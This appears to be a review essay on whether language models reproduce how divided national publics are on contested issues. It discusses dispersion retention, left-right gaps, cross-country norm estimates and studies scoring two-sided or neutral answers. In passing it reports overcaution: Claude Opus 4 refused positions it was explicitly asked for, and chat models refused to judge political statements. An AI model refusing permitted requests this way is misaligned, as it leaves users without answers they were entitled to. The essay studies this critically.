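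Opinion in Canada has shifted more clearly from majority agreement to division. In 2023, 58% of Canadians supported gender-affirming care for teenagers with parental consent. In 2026, 43% supported it and 41% opposed it. Someone relying on the 2023 figure would not know that the issue is now controversial there, as measured by the dispersion of opinion.

### What Americans and Britons say matters to them

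People can disagree about something without it mattering much to their politics. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name "one political or social issue that matters to you personally". They began with this question because their experiment tested how people judge political campaigns that contact voters through an AI chatbot instead of a human, and they wanted each participant to think about a subject they cared about.

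The British answered in February 2026 and the Americans in March. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into 15 categories, after checking its choices against their own on 50 answers. Agreement between the two researchers and the model was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The most common answers in both countries were the economy and cost of living, immigration, healthcare and climate change. American respondents also often named abortion and gun policy, which British respondents rarely mentioned. Britons named healthcare and the cost of living more often than Americans did. A test of political neutrality built around abortion and guns would therefore focus on subjects that few Britons consider their main concern.

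This finding is about salience, and low salience doesn't prove agreement, because each person could name only one issue. If half of a country wanted abortion to be legal and half wanted it banned, but everyone worried more about rent, nobody would name abortion. People may also not mention an issue because the law has not changed for years or because no party is campaigning on it.

Opinion surveys suggest that abortion is fairly settled in Britain. In 2025, 20% of people in the United Kingdom called it morally unacceptable, less than half the American share. People can also agree about a highly salient issue. For example, many people can name the cost of living, and all want it to fall. The participants came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and party, so the large contrast over abortion and guns is more reliable than any small difference between the two countries.

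### When apparent agreement may not be sincere

A survey can also overstate agreement because people are afraid or embarrassed to say what they think. Nigerian law punishes sex between men with prison, and supporting gay organisations has also been a crime there since 2014. Evans and colleagues surveyed Nigerians face to face, so anyone who accepted homosexuality had to say so to a stranger. Some of the 96% who called it unacceptable may have done so to protect themselves.

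Only 2% of Nigerians told Pew that they favoured same-sex marriage. Others may have hidden their support out of fear, but for the country to be evenly divided, nearly half of the remaining respondents would have to have done so. If one in five had, true support would be about 22%, and a large majority would still be opposed. Fear could more easily conceal an even split in a country where a survey found 70% on one side.

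In the same interviews, Nigerians were split over divorce (55% called it unacceptable) and alcohol (56%), as they were over contraception, so they were not giving the strictest answer to every question. Pressure could still have affected their answers about homosexuality, because the law does not threaten people who approve of divorce.

People can be under social pressure in permissive countries too. Swedes may not want to tell an interviewer that they object to abortion or same-sex marriage. Pew interviewed Swedes by telephone and found 95% support for legal abortion and 92% for same-sex marriage. Ipsos, whose surveys are mostly completed online, found 86% support for legal abortion in 2022 and 73% for same-sex marriage in 2026. Some people may be franker without an interviewer, but Ipsos also counted people who gave no opinion on abortion and separated support for marriage from support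 for other legal recognition, so the difference can't be attributed to social pressure alone. Both pollsters found large majorities in favour of legal abortion and same-sex marriage.

In some countries, many people express no view. Ipsos asked whether people supported LGBT people being open with everyone about their sexual orientation or gender identity. In Japan, 29% were in favour and 10% were opposed, so supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The other 61% took neither side. They may not care, may not have thought about it, or may prefer not to say. Reporting only the balance between supporters and opponents would make opinion in Japan look far more settled than the survey can show.

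Researchers can get around some of this reluctance with a list experiment. They show a random half of the sample a list of harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first half agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive one, and nobody has to reveal their own answer. If a direct question had found only 5% agreement, much of the apparent consensus would come from pressure. The method needs large samples to give a precise figure, and it can fail if people don't trust that their answers are hidden. It can show whether agreement is sincere, but not how a model should treat agreement produced by repression.

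## Whether language models reproduce how divided a country is

Researchers can check a model against opinion surveys by asking it to predict the answers. This tests what the model can say about public opinion when asked, which is only one of the behaviours that make up its contested-topic map. But a model that can't predict how divided a country is will describe that country correctly only by luck.

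### What a model has to predict

Most of these studies use personas. Researchers write a short profile of each person who took a real survey, give the model the profile and a survey question, and ask it to answer as that person would. They collect hundreds of these answers into an artificial sample and compare it with the real one. Other studies ask the model directly for a country's average answer.

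A model can be right or wrong about a country's average, the spread of answers within the country, and the differences between countries. In the invented country B, 50 people answered 2 and 50 answered 4. A model that answered 3 for all 100 would get the average right but show no disagreement. Country C's average is 3.9, which is 0.9 points higher than B's. A model that estimated 3.2 for B and 3.65 for C would be close on both averages but would halve the difference between them.

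The spread matters most here because it is the dispersion of opinion.

### Averages

The oldest of these studies, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), compared a model's answers only with survey averages. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country, in 21 pairs of countries and languages. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. Errors were more than five times as common in the languages with the fewest websites as in those with the most.

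The researchers also expected GPT-4o to do better on controversial questions, because people argue about them online and so produce more text for it to learn from. They measured controversy by the standard deviation of the survey answers and found only a negligible link between controversy and the error rate.

This is weak evidence about contested questions. The researchers compared error and controversy across whole countries and broad topics, which could hide a link between the two on individual questions. They also allowed larger misses when the average was higher. On a scale from 1 to 10, a prediction counts as an error if it is 1 point off an average of 2, but it has to be 4 points off an average of 8. Even a reliable result would show only that division doesn't make an average harder to predict. GPT-4o could have got every average right without any information about how divided people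 were.

### Spread within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, directly tested the spread of answers, using 10,000 pairings of a real respondent with a question from the World Values Survey, across 12 countries. Each persona described the person in about 60 words, giving their age, sex, country and religion, and how traditional, trusting and active in the community they were. The six questions covered the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders than women, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

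The study's main measure is dispersion retention:

standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this for each question in each country and then averaged the results. A score of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. At 0.5, the model's answers have only a quarter of the variance of people's answers, and at 0 the model gives everyone the same answer. A score above 1 means the model makes people look more divided than they are.

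Ten of the eleven off-the-shelf models had been through post-training, and all ten scored below 1, from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's answers were more spread out than GPT-4o's but less accurate, matching the real person's answer 43% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would also have matched 53% of the time.

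Ziaei also trained five versions of two open models on other questions from the same survey. The most accurate, a version of Tulu 3 70B, matched people's answers 58% of the time but had a dispersion retention of only 0.50. The table shows its results by country.

| Country | Answers correct | Dispersion retention | Retention that the personas could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
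| Australia | 58% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 57% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 59% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 54% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 63% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 52% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 67% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 61% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model got more answers right for Nigerians than for Americans, but it portrayed Nigerians as nearly identical to one another. Someone checking only its accuracy would conclude that it described Nigeria better.

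The last column matters because people with the same persona often disagree. A model that gives one answer per persona can't reproduce that disagreement, however much it has learned about the country. Ziaei estimated how much spread would remain if a model gave the true average answer of everyone who shared each persona. The estimate averaged about 0.31, so a score well below 1 is partly due to the method.

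Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria fall below even that level, which means the model missed differences between personas that affect people's answers there. The five Western countries are well above it, but this isn't necessarily a success, because a model can produce extra spread by exaggerating how far someone's profile determines their opinions.

The most extreme result came from the question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, which people answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the survey asked the question, and this was correct for 79% of them. But in Kenya, respondents' average answer was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, about two-thirds of the maximum possible on this scale. The standard deviation was 1.99 in Nigeria and 1.73 in Bangladesh. The model's uniform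 answers therefore missed a controversy in Kenya, as measured by dispersion.

GPT-4o also gave the same answer to this question every time, so the extra training on survey data can't be the whole explanation. Ziaei suspects that post-training teaches models to give the socially desirable answer. Developers have good reason to want models to condemn wife-beating, but the task here was to predict what a particular Kenyan would say. If post-training keeps a model from attributing an opinion even to people who hold it, the model's answers will understate how common that opinion is.

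The result changed when Ziaei asked GPT-4o how likely a person with each persona was to give each answer, and then drew answers at random from those probabilities. The model's spread on the wife-beating question was then almost the same as people's (1.02). But the same prompt made people look twice as divided as they are about the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees, and raised average retention across all six questions to 1.34. The wife-beating result might reflect real information about how opinion varies, but GPT-4o may simply have spread its probabilities over any scale it was given. The persona method mostly missed controversies, while asking for probabilities also produced false ones.

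Ziaei could also see when the spread shrank, because Tulu 3 is a post-trained version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and its developers released it at several stages. Before post-training, dispersion retention was 1.21 in the five Western countries and 1.22 in the other seven. After the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, it was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Later stages changed little. The original model was no more accurate than the post-trained ones, so some of its spread was probably noise. But it was about equally noisy for both groups of countries, and post-training reduced the spread much more for the non-Western ones.

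Nearly all the other post-trained models in the study showed a similar gap between Western and non-Western countries. The exception was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose gap was at most 0.08, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. Six questions are a narrow basis for judging 12 countries, and Ziaei wrote every prompt in English.

Another problem is that models may have seen the published results of a survey this well known. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by registering GPT-4.1's predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They simulated 1,271 residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county, giving the model each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions from the previous year. The model then predicted their answers to 22 new questions, mostly about local matters such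 as shops, travel and housing.

GPT-4.1 ranked the questions fairly well by their average answers (a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking), but much worse by how much people disagreed (0.31, not statistically significant). Survey noise can't explain the low correlation, because two random halves of the real sample ranked the questions by disagreement almost identically (0.92). The model also understated disagreement overall. Its answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real ones, which corresponds to a standard deviation roughly 77% as large.

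This is the most direct test of whether a model can tell which questions divide people. It covers only one American metropolitan area, but the result is more striking because GPT-4.1 had far more information about each person than a 60-word persona provides and was predicting opinion in a country that English text covers heavily. The study is weaker evidence about politics, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on most of these questions. The model's ranking of the questions by the gap between the two groups was almost unrelated to the real ranking (correlation 0.08).

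### Which proposals divide left from right

A country's spread of opinion doesn't show what its left and right disagree about. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) examines these disagreements using proposals from each country's own politics rather than an issue list made for another country. The data come from websites where volunteers repeatedly chose between two policy proposals. The Chilean site had 90 proposals from 2019. The French site had 120 and the Brazilian site had 67, all from the 2022 presidential elections.

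The researchers used 20 choices made by each of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. They gave open models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) the same choices, along with each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale. The prompts were in Spanish, French and Portuguese.

To find out which proposals divided left from right, they gave each proposal a popularity score. If two proposals have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that someone prefers A is

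1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A proposal with a score 1 point higher than its rival's would win 73% of the time. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia calculated separate scores for the left and the right, and subtracted one from the other to get each proposal's left-right gap. If a model has learned what divides a country, its gaps should correlate strongly with the real ones.

At first, the prompts gave a person's position as a bare number, such as 3 out of 10, without saying which end of the scale was left. The researchers later added labels for the two ends and repeated the test with one model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the correlations between the model's left-right gaps and people's. Each cell has two figures because the researchers ran every choice with each proposal first, to check whether the order mattered.

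| Country | Scale without labels | Scale with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.44 and −0.47 | 0.41 and 0.39 |
| France | 0.49 and 0.23 | 0.83 and 0.60 |
| Brazil | 0.41 and 0.04 | 0.77 and 0.60 |

Without labels on the scale, the model tended to give Chileans on the left the preferences of the right, and vice versa. With labels, it reproduced much of the French and Brazilian patterns and some of the Chilean one. Its errors on Chile therefore came at least partly from misinterpreting the scale, and the same problem could affect other studies that give models numbers without labels. The researchers chose this model and added the labels after seeing the first results, so the improvement still needs testing on other models.

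Even with labels, the model exaggerated the division. Its left-right gaps were about 2.7 times as large as the real ones in Chile, 1.2 to 1.6 times in France and 1.1 to 1.4 times in Brazil.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also used a neural network to place people on a two-dimensional map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, which used the scale without labels, the variance of simulated people's positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the real variance. In Chile, adding the labels reduced it further. The simulated left and right disagreed more sharply than the real ones, even though simulated people differed much less overall. A model with this pattern could overstate how partisan a question is and understate how divided the public is.

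The short profiles probably explain part of this. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position, so the model often received identical profiles for different people. It may have relied heavily on political position because the profiles contained little other information.

The models' individual choices were also unreliable. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of their choices when the scale had no labels, and as many as 43% in Brazil when it had them. On a set of Chilean choices held back for testing, the models agreed with the real person 53% to 61% of the time, while always picking the more popular proposal would have matched 68% of the time. The human participants were volunteers, so even a perfect match would not show that a model could describe the French or Brazilian public as a whole.

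### Differences between countries

Models also underestimate how much countries differ from one another. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a study in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, would be in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

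For each scenario, the study divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the real averages. This ratio is similar to dispersion retention, but it measures differences between societies rather than disagreement within them. It averaged 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for the other two models, so all four understated the differences between societies by more than half on average.

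The models' ratings differed enough between situations such as a funeral and a party, but too little between societies. A tendency to avoid extreme numbers does not fully explain this, because within a single society the models' ratings varied more across the 150 scenarios than people's did.

Doubling the estimated differences would not solve the problem either, because the models were often wrong about which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. It was higher for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about what different cultures consider vulgar. Saudi Arabia and Algeria allowed a particularly direct comparison, because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the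 researchers asked in English or Arabic.

This study covered everyday manners rather than politics, and it didn't measure how much people within a society disagreed. But the same error of making countries too similar could make settled political questions look contested. Suppose a model estimated what share of people call abortion morally wrong in Sweden, the United States and Indonesia, and halved each country's distance from the average of the three. It would put Sweden at 27% instead of 5%, and Indonesia at 71% instead of 93%. Both countries would look much more divided than they are, while the United States would hardly change. Making people within a country too similar has the opposite effect, because the country then looks less divided than it is.

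*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) examined moral questions of this kind, including divorce and euthanasia. The variance between countries in the models' scores was only about 5% to 28% of the variance in the World Values Survey. The models also didn't reliably identify the issues on which countries differed most. These results agree with the newer evidence, but all the models were tiny by current standards, and they included GPT-2, from 2019, so the study provides little evidence about the systems people use today.

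### American divisions or uniformity?

So far, models have erred more by understating disagreement than by applying American divisions. In Ziaei's results, simulated Nigerians hardly disagree with one another at all, whereas they would disagree roughly as Americans do if the model applied American divisions to Nigeria. Post-trained models also flattened American opinion, though less than Nigerian opinion, and retention in the survey-trained model was higher for Britain and Australia than for the United States. The errors seem to differ between rich Western countries and the rest, rather than between the United States and everywhere else.

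Uniform answers can still lean American. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its US estimates. The answers were also close to the models' estimates for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. But when the researchers compared the same answers with real ratings from 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The models' default answers therefore reflected their own estimates of American ratings, which were not especially accurate.

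Models show a related tendency when they give their own opinions rather than predict other people's. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people and of people in more Western European countries. The survey doesn't cover the United States, so the study can't show whether the models' answers were even closer to those of Americans.

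Ibrahim and colleagues refer to companion work by Kaufman and colleagues, which places 65 language models on the same scales as the people in their 141-country study. As examples of what this makes possible, they mention a model at the 31st percentile of world opinion and one that is more socially liberal than three-quarters of the population in 74 of 137 countries. Such figures can show whether a model leans liberal or conservative, but not whether it reproduces a country's divisions, because they give each model a single position and so can't be compared with the differences among many people's answers.

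The link between Americans' social and economic views is unusually strong, which allows a more precise test of whether models apply American divisions elsewhere. A researcher could have a model answer as thousands of Austrians or Kenyans and check whether their social and economic views are linked as strongly as Americans' are. If so, the model would be applying an American division to those countries, even if it understated how much people there disagree overall. None of these studies reports this test.

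The exaggerated left-right gaps in Chile, France and Brazil come closest to such a result. We would expect them from a model that had learned from American politics, where someone's ideology predicts a great deal about their opinions, but also from any model that had to guess a stranger's views from their age, sex and political position. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had no American sample, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also can't show how much the model had learned about each country, because a proposal that divides the French left and right might divide Americans in the same way.

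## Which topics language models treat as contested, and for whom

To learn which topics a model treats as contested, and for whom, researchers have to examine the answers it would give users in different countries. Its predictions of what a country's people think are not enough, because predicting opinion is a different task from answering a user who lives there.

### What a direct test needs

In a direct test, a researcher asks a model the same questions on behalf of users in several countries, for example by having each user mention where they live, and records how often the model presents each question as two-sided. The researcher then compares these rates with surveys of how divided each country is on that question.

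A model is US-centred if American division predicts how it answers people in other countries, even after allowing for how divided their own countries are. A regression over all the questions, and all the countries except the United States, can estimate this:

T = a + bL + gA

T is the share of answers that present the question as two-sided, L is how divided the user's country is, and A is how divided the United States is. The number b measures how closely the model follows division in the user's country, and g measures how closely it follows division in the United States. The number a is the share of two-sided answers when neither country is divided, a sign of general caution.

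The percentages in the next table are invented. They show how often four imaginary models present four questions as two-sided to a user outside the United States.

| Question | Americans | User's country | Model that follows the user's country | US-centred model | Cautious model | Cautious and US-centred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divided | Divided | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | Divided | Agreed | 20% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
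| 3 | Agreed | Divided | 80% | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| 4 | Agreed | Agreed | 20% | 20% | 80% | 65% |

The US-centred model and the cautious model both give two sides on a question that divides Americans but not people in the country concerned. A researcher who found a chatbot giving Swedes both sides of the abortion debate therefore couldn't tell which of the two it was. The models differ on questions that don't divide Americans, where the cautious model still gives both sides and the US-centred model rarely does. The US-centred model so misses controversies that exist locally but not in the US, on questions like contraception in India.

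We can find g by comparing questions that differ only in whether Americans are divided (1 with 3, and 2 with 4). The difference is 60 points for the US-centred model, 30 for the model that is also cautious, and zero for the other two.

A positive g could still mislead, because a model that had learned which questions are divisive worldwide would also appear to follow the United States. Abortion, for example, divides many countries. Repeating the calculation with Germany or Brazil in America's place can check for this. If their divisions predict the model's behaviour just as well, the model isn't specifically US-centred. The test also needs questions that divide some countries and not others, because otherwise L and A rise and fall together and no calculation can separate their effects. Factual questions with a clear answer belong in a different test.

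No published study appears to meet this standard. Kazemi and colleagues had part of the necessary data, the spread of survey answers, but compared it only with GPT-4o's errors in predicting averages. Other studies score models' answers but don't measure how divided each country is, so their results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

### Scoring two-sided answers

*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2025) provides a good score for two-sidedness. The study asked seven models questions about the human rights of 205 national and stateless groups, such as whether people of a given nationality should have the right to seek asylum. An answer counted as hedging if it referred to an opposing view, even briefly or by implication, but not if it mentioned the view only to refute it or simply described how a country's law protects the right. Two small models, one of which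 was also among the seven tested, classified the answers, and the study recorded hedging only when both agreed.

Claude Sonnet 4 hedged at least once on 2% of the 205 groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 29%. In four of the seven models, hedging depended to a statistically significant degree on which group the question named. The evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the other three of those four models each hedged on only 5 to 22 groups, which is too few for the standard test to be reliable.

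One model affirmed without reservation that one group had the right to return to its country, but listed arguments against the same right for another group. Models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and none hedged about slavery or torture.

A model can therefore treat the same right as settled for one nationality and contested for another. But the study by Javed and colleagues varies the people a question is about, and a direct test would vary the user who asks it. They also had no data on public opinion and judged the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they regard as a consensus.

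*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) uses a simpler score, the share of answers such as "debatable", "neutral" or "both" on issues that lack a consensus. The score varies with the task. The paper found that models leaned strongly towards their preferred side when they debated an issue or judged other people's arguments about it, so a test that used only one kind of request could misjudge how a model treats the same topic in other kinds.

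Even for issues that divide Americans, models don't always give both sides. *IssueBench* (2025) asked models to write texts, in English, about 212 political issues, nearly all of which lack public consensus. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took the same position in at least half of its texts. The issues on which GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral were politically contested. But models consistently argued for gender-inclusive language and for cutting carbon emissions, although American opinion is divided on both. A model that copied American divisions would treat both issues as contested, so if models do apply those divisions elsewhere, they are likely to do so only on some issues.

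Models also differ in how cautious they are in general. In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position in more than 30% of its responses on each of 19 issues, or about 18% of the issues tested, even though the prompts explicitly asked for one. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. A researcher who tested only Claude Opus 4, and only on issues that divide Americans, might mistake its general caution for a US-centred view of which topics are contested.

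Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) show in *CIVICS* how one cautious model can create an apparent difference between countries. They collected 699 statements on subjects such as immigration and LGBTQI rights from governments, campaign groups and other sources in nine national settings. They asked five chat models whether each statement was true, in its original wording and, if that wasn't English, in English translation too. The models refused to answer 351 times. When statements were translated into English, the models refused about 14% of the time for Turkish statements, 9% for Italian, 8% for German and 6% for French.

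The refusals are weak evidence that models find Turkish politics especially sensitive. A single model, Qwen1.5, produced 257 of them, and the reason it gave most often in English was that it had no access to real-time information, which is unrelated to whether a statement is controversial. The statements also differed from country to country, so the refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

A comparison within one country avoids that problem. The same German statements led to 77 refusals in English and 29 in German. The language of a question can therefore change how cautious a model is, so a direct test that used language as a proxy for country would confuse the effects of the two.

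### Topics that GPT-4 considered controversial in four countries

Most of these studies use one list of issues for every country. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) drew up separate lists for the United States, China, Germany and Japan by asking GPT-4, in each country's main language, for topics that are controversial or uncontroversial there. They then had it write several questions on each topic. For the United States, GPT-4 listed euthanasia as controversial, and Thanksgiving and national parks as uncontroversial. The lists for the four countries contain 99 controversial and 81 uncontroversial topics in total.

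The researchers took "controversial" to mean less widely agreed on than other topics, which is close to dispersion. But they used GPT-4, not national surveys, to assess what people agree on. Two of them read the questions in English and removed those that were too vague. The team also recruited 562 annotators, who rated the questions GPT-4 had labelled controversial as significantly more controversial than the rest.

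That check is useful but limited. The researchers selected annotators for Chinese, German or Japanese by language, and someone fluent in Japanese doesn't necessarily live in Japan or know what divides people there. Many labels could also be wrong even if the average difference is significant. Because GPT-4 chose the topics, the lists partly reflect what it labels as contested. If it had listed a question that divides only Americans as controversial in Japan, the study would have treated it as a Japanese controversy.

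Moore and colleagues then measured whether other models answered related questions consistently. A consistent model that calls euthanasia morally acceptable would usually also support making it legal. Their inconsistency score is 0 if a model always takes the same side on a topic, and at most about 0.46 when there are two possible answers.

Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones in every country and language tested. The gap differed a lot between models. Llama 3, from Meta, was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. On American topics, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights. Before post-training, it scored about 0.2 and 0.1, so the sharp contrast between topics appeared only afterwards.

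People were inconsistent too. The 84 participants who answered questions about the controversial American topics had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3. There was no human comparison for the other three countries.

These results may reflect how GPT-4 wrote the questions rather than any information models have about what is controversial in each country. For uncontroversial topics, answering "yes" meant supporting the topic in 91% to 98% of questions, depending on the country. For controversial topics, in each country's own language, that was true of only 64% to 82%. A model that tended to answer "yes" to everything would therefore have looked more consistent on uncontroversial topics, even if it had no information about public opinion.

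Consistency is also an indirect sign of how a model treats a topic. A model could be perfectly consistent by giving a balanced answer to every question about euthanasia, or inconsistent by flatly supporting it in one answer and opposing it in the next. The study shows that models behave differently on topics that GPT-4 labels controversial. But it never compares how divided two countries are on the same question, so it can't show whether American division explains the models' behaviour elsewhere.

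The translated questions come a little closer to such a comparison. The researchers put the controversial American topics to models in Chinese, German and Japanese, and the larger models mostly took the same side as in English. This could mean that the models are US-centred or that their opinions are stable across languages, and telling which would require surveys from the other countries.

### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

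Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured two-sidedness more directly. They gathered 13,374 news articles from American outlets' coverage of China and Chinese outlets' coverage of the United States. They used software to group the articles by subject, then picked 30 issues about each country from the groups. They combined each issue with 100 realistic requests, such as one for a letter or a report outline, in three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts.

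Two of the four models tested were American (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3). Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five grades from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, with a separate category for refusals. Its choices agreed well with human labels on 500 texts. The middle grade covers texts that are balanced or purely descriptive, and the table shows how often each model's texts fell into it.

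| Model | About the US, in English | About the US, in Chinese | About China, in English | About China, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 61% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 53% | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen-3 | 67% | 53% | 58% | 45% |

All four models were neutral more often in English than in Chinese, and more often about the United States than about China. The choice of issues may explain the second difference, so it does not show that models treat American questions as more contested. The Chinese issues came from American news, so they include cyber-espionage and the treatment of the Uyghurs, which are harder to write about in a balanced way than American issues such as youth exchanges and the space race.

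To separate the effects of language and of a model's origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of shares, p and q, with their average, m:

½ Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log(q_i / m_i)

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it can't exceed 1. If 35% of texts on an issue were favourable in one language and 65% in the other, and the rest were unfavourable, the result would be about 0.066.

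The researchers measured the language effect by comparing English and Chinese texts from models with the same origin, and the origin effect by comparing American and Chinese models writing in the same language. The language effect averaged 0.066 and the origin effect 0.056. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the figures for individual issues vary far more.

| Issue | Effect of prompt language | Effect of model origin |
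|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
| China's approach to COVID-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| US approach to gun violence | 0.023 | 0.046 |

Texts in Chinese and texts from Chinese models tended to be more favorable to China and more critical of the United States. GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English and mostly supportive in Chinese, so it treated the subject as open for readers of English and closer to settled for readers of Chinese.

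Refusals were rare on most issues, but they also varied with the models' country of origin. The Chinese models refused about 21% of requests about Chinese foreign surveillance, compared with 1.5% for the American models. Lim and Röttger present the findings on origin as descriptive because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and in other ways the researchers couldn't control.

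Of the studies, this one comes closest to a direct test in one respect, because it scores neutrality on the same issues in two languages. The issues that models treated as contested changed with the language, which is evidence against the idea that models apply one set of American divisions to everyone. But language is only a rough guide to a user's country. A request in Chinese could come from Singapore or Taiwan, and one in English from almost anywhere. Most of the issues also concern relations between states or one state's conduct, and the study has no data on how much Americans or Chinese people disagree about them among themselves. Surveys on these issues might not be reliable in China, where people may hesitate to criticise their government.

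A question can be settled within each of two countries but contested between them. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, including territorial disputes. The models took a side in almost every case. When asked in English, all nine favoured Greece over Turkey in the dispute about the Aegean islands, although two changed sides when the researchers reworded the question. Some questions named two options to choose from, which discourages neutral answers.

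Where the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. If most Greeks back Greece and most Turks back Turkey, a model that does this treats the question as settled in both languages but gives opposite answers. It would pass a test based only on national surveys of disagreement within each country, but a user might still want to know that the other country disagrees.

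### Chinese positions in answers about other countries

A model can also apply one country's sensitivities to another without the United States being involved. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food and geography to elections and human rights. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

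Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that any mention of China was relevant, a 2 meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely addressed the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. The table shows how often each model's answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics, excluding Taiwan.

| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
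|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

These percentages cover only the ten worst of the 40 topics. Across all 40, the evaluation flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, or about 10%, apparently in the English run. Almost none of the answers about food, geography and education were flagged. The ten worst topics include each country's policy on Taiwan, which is hard to discuss without mentioning China's position. Answers about other countries' domestic politics are stronger evidence of the problem. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, the models diverted to China in 23% of cases in English and 65% in Mandarin.

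The method has several weaknesses, most of which CEIAS acknowledges. The author ran each question only once per model and language, and used a model rather than a panel of human raters to score the answers. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore describe what OpenRouter users might have seen in April 2026, and the same models may behave differently in their makers' own apps. The author also didn't compare these models with models from other countries.

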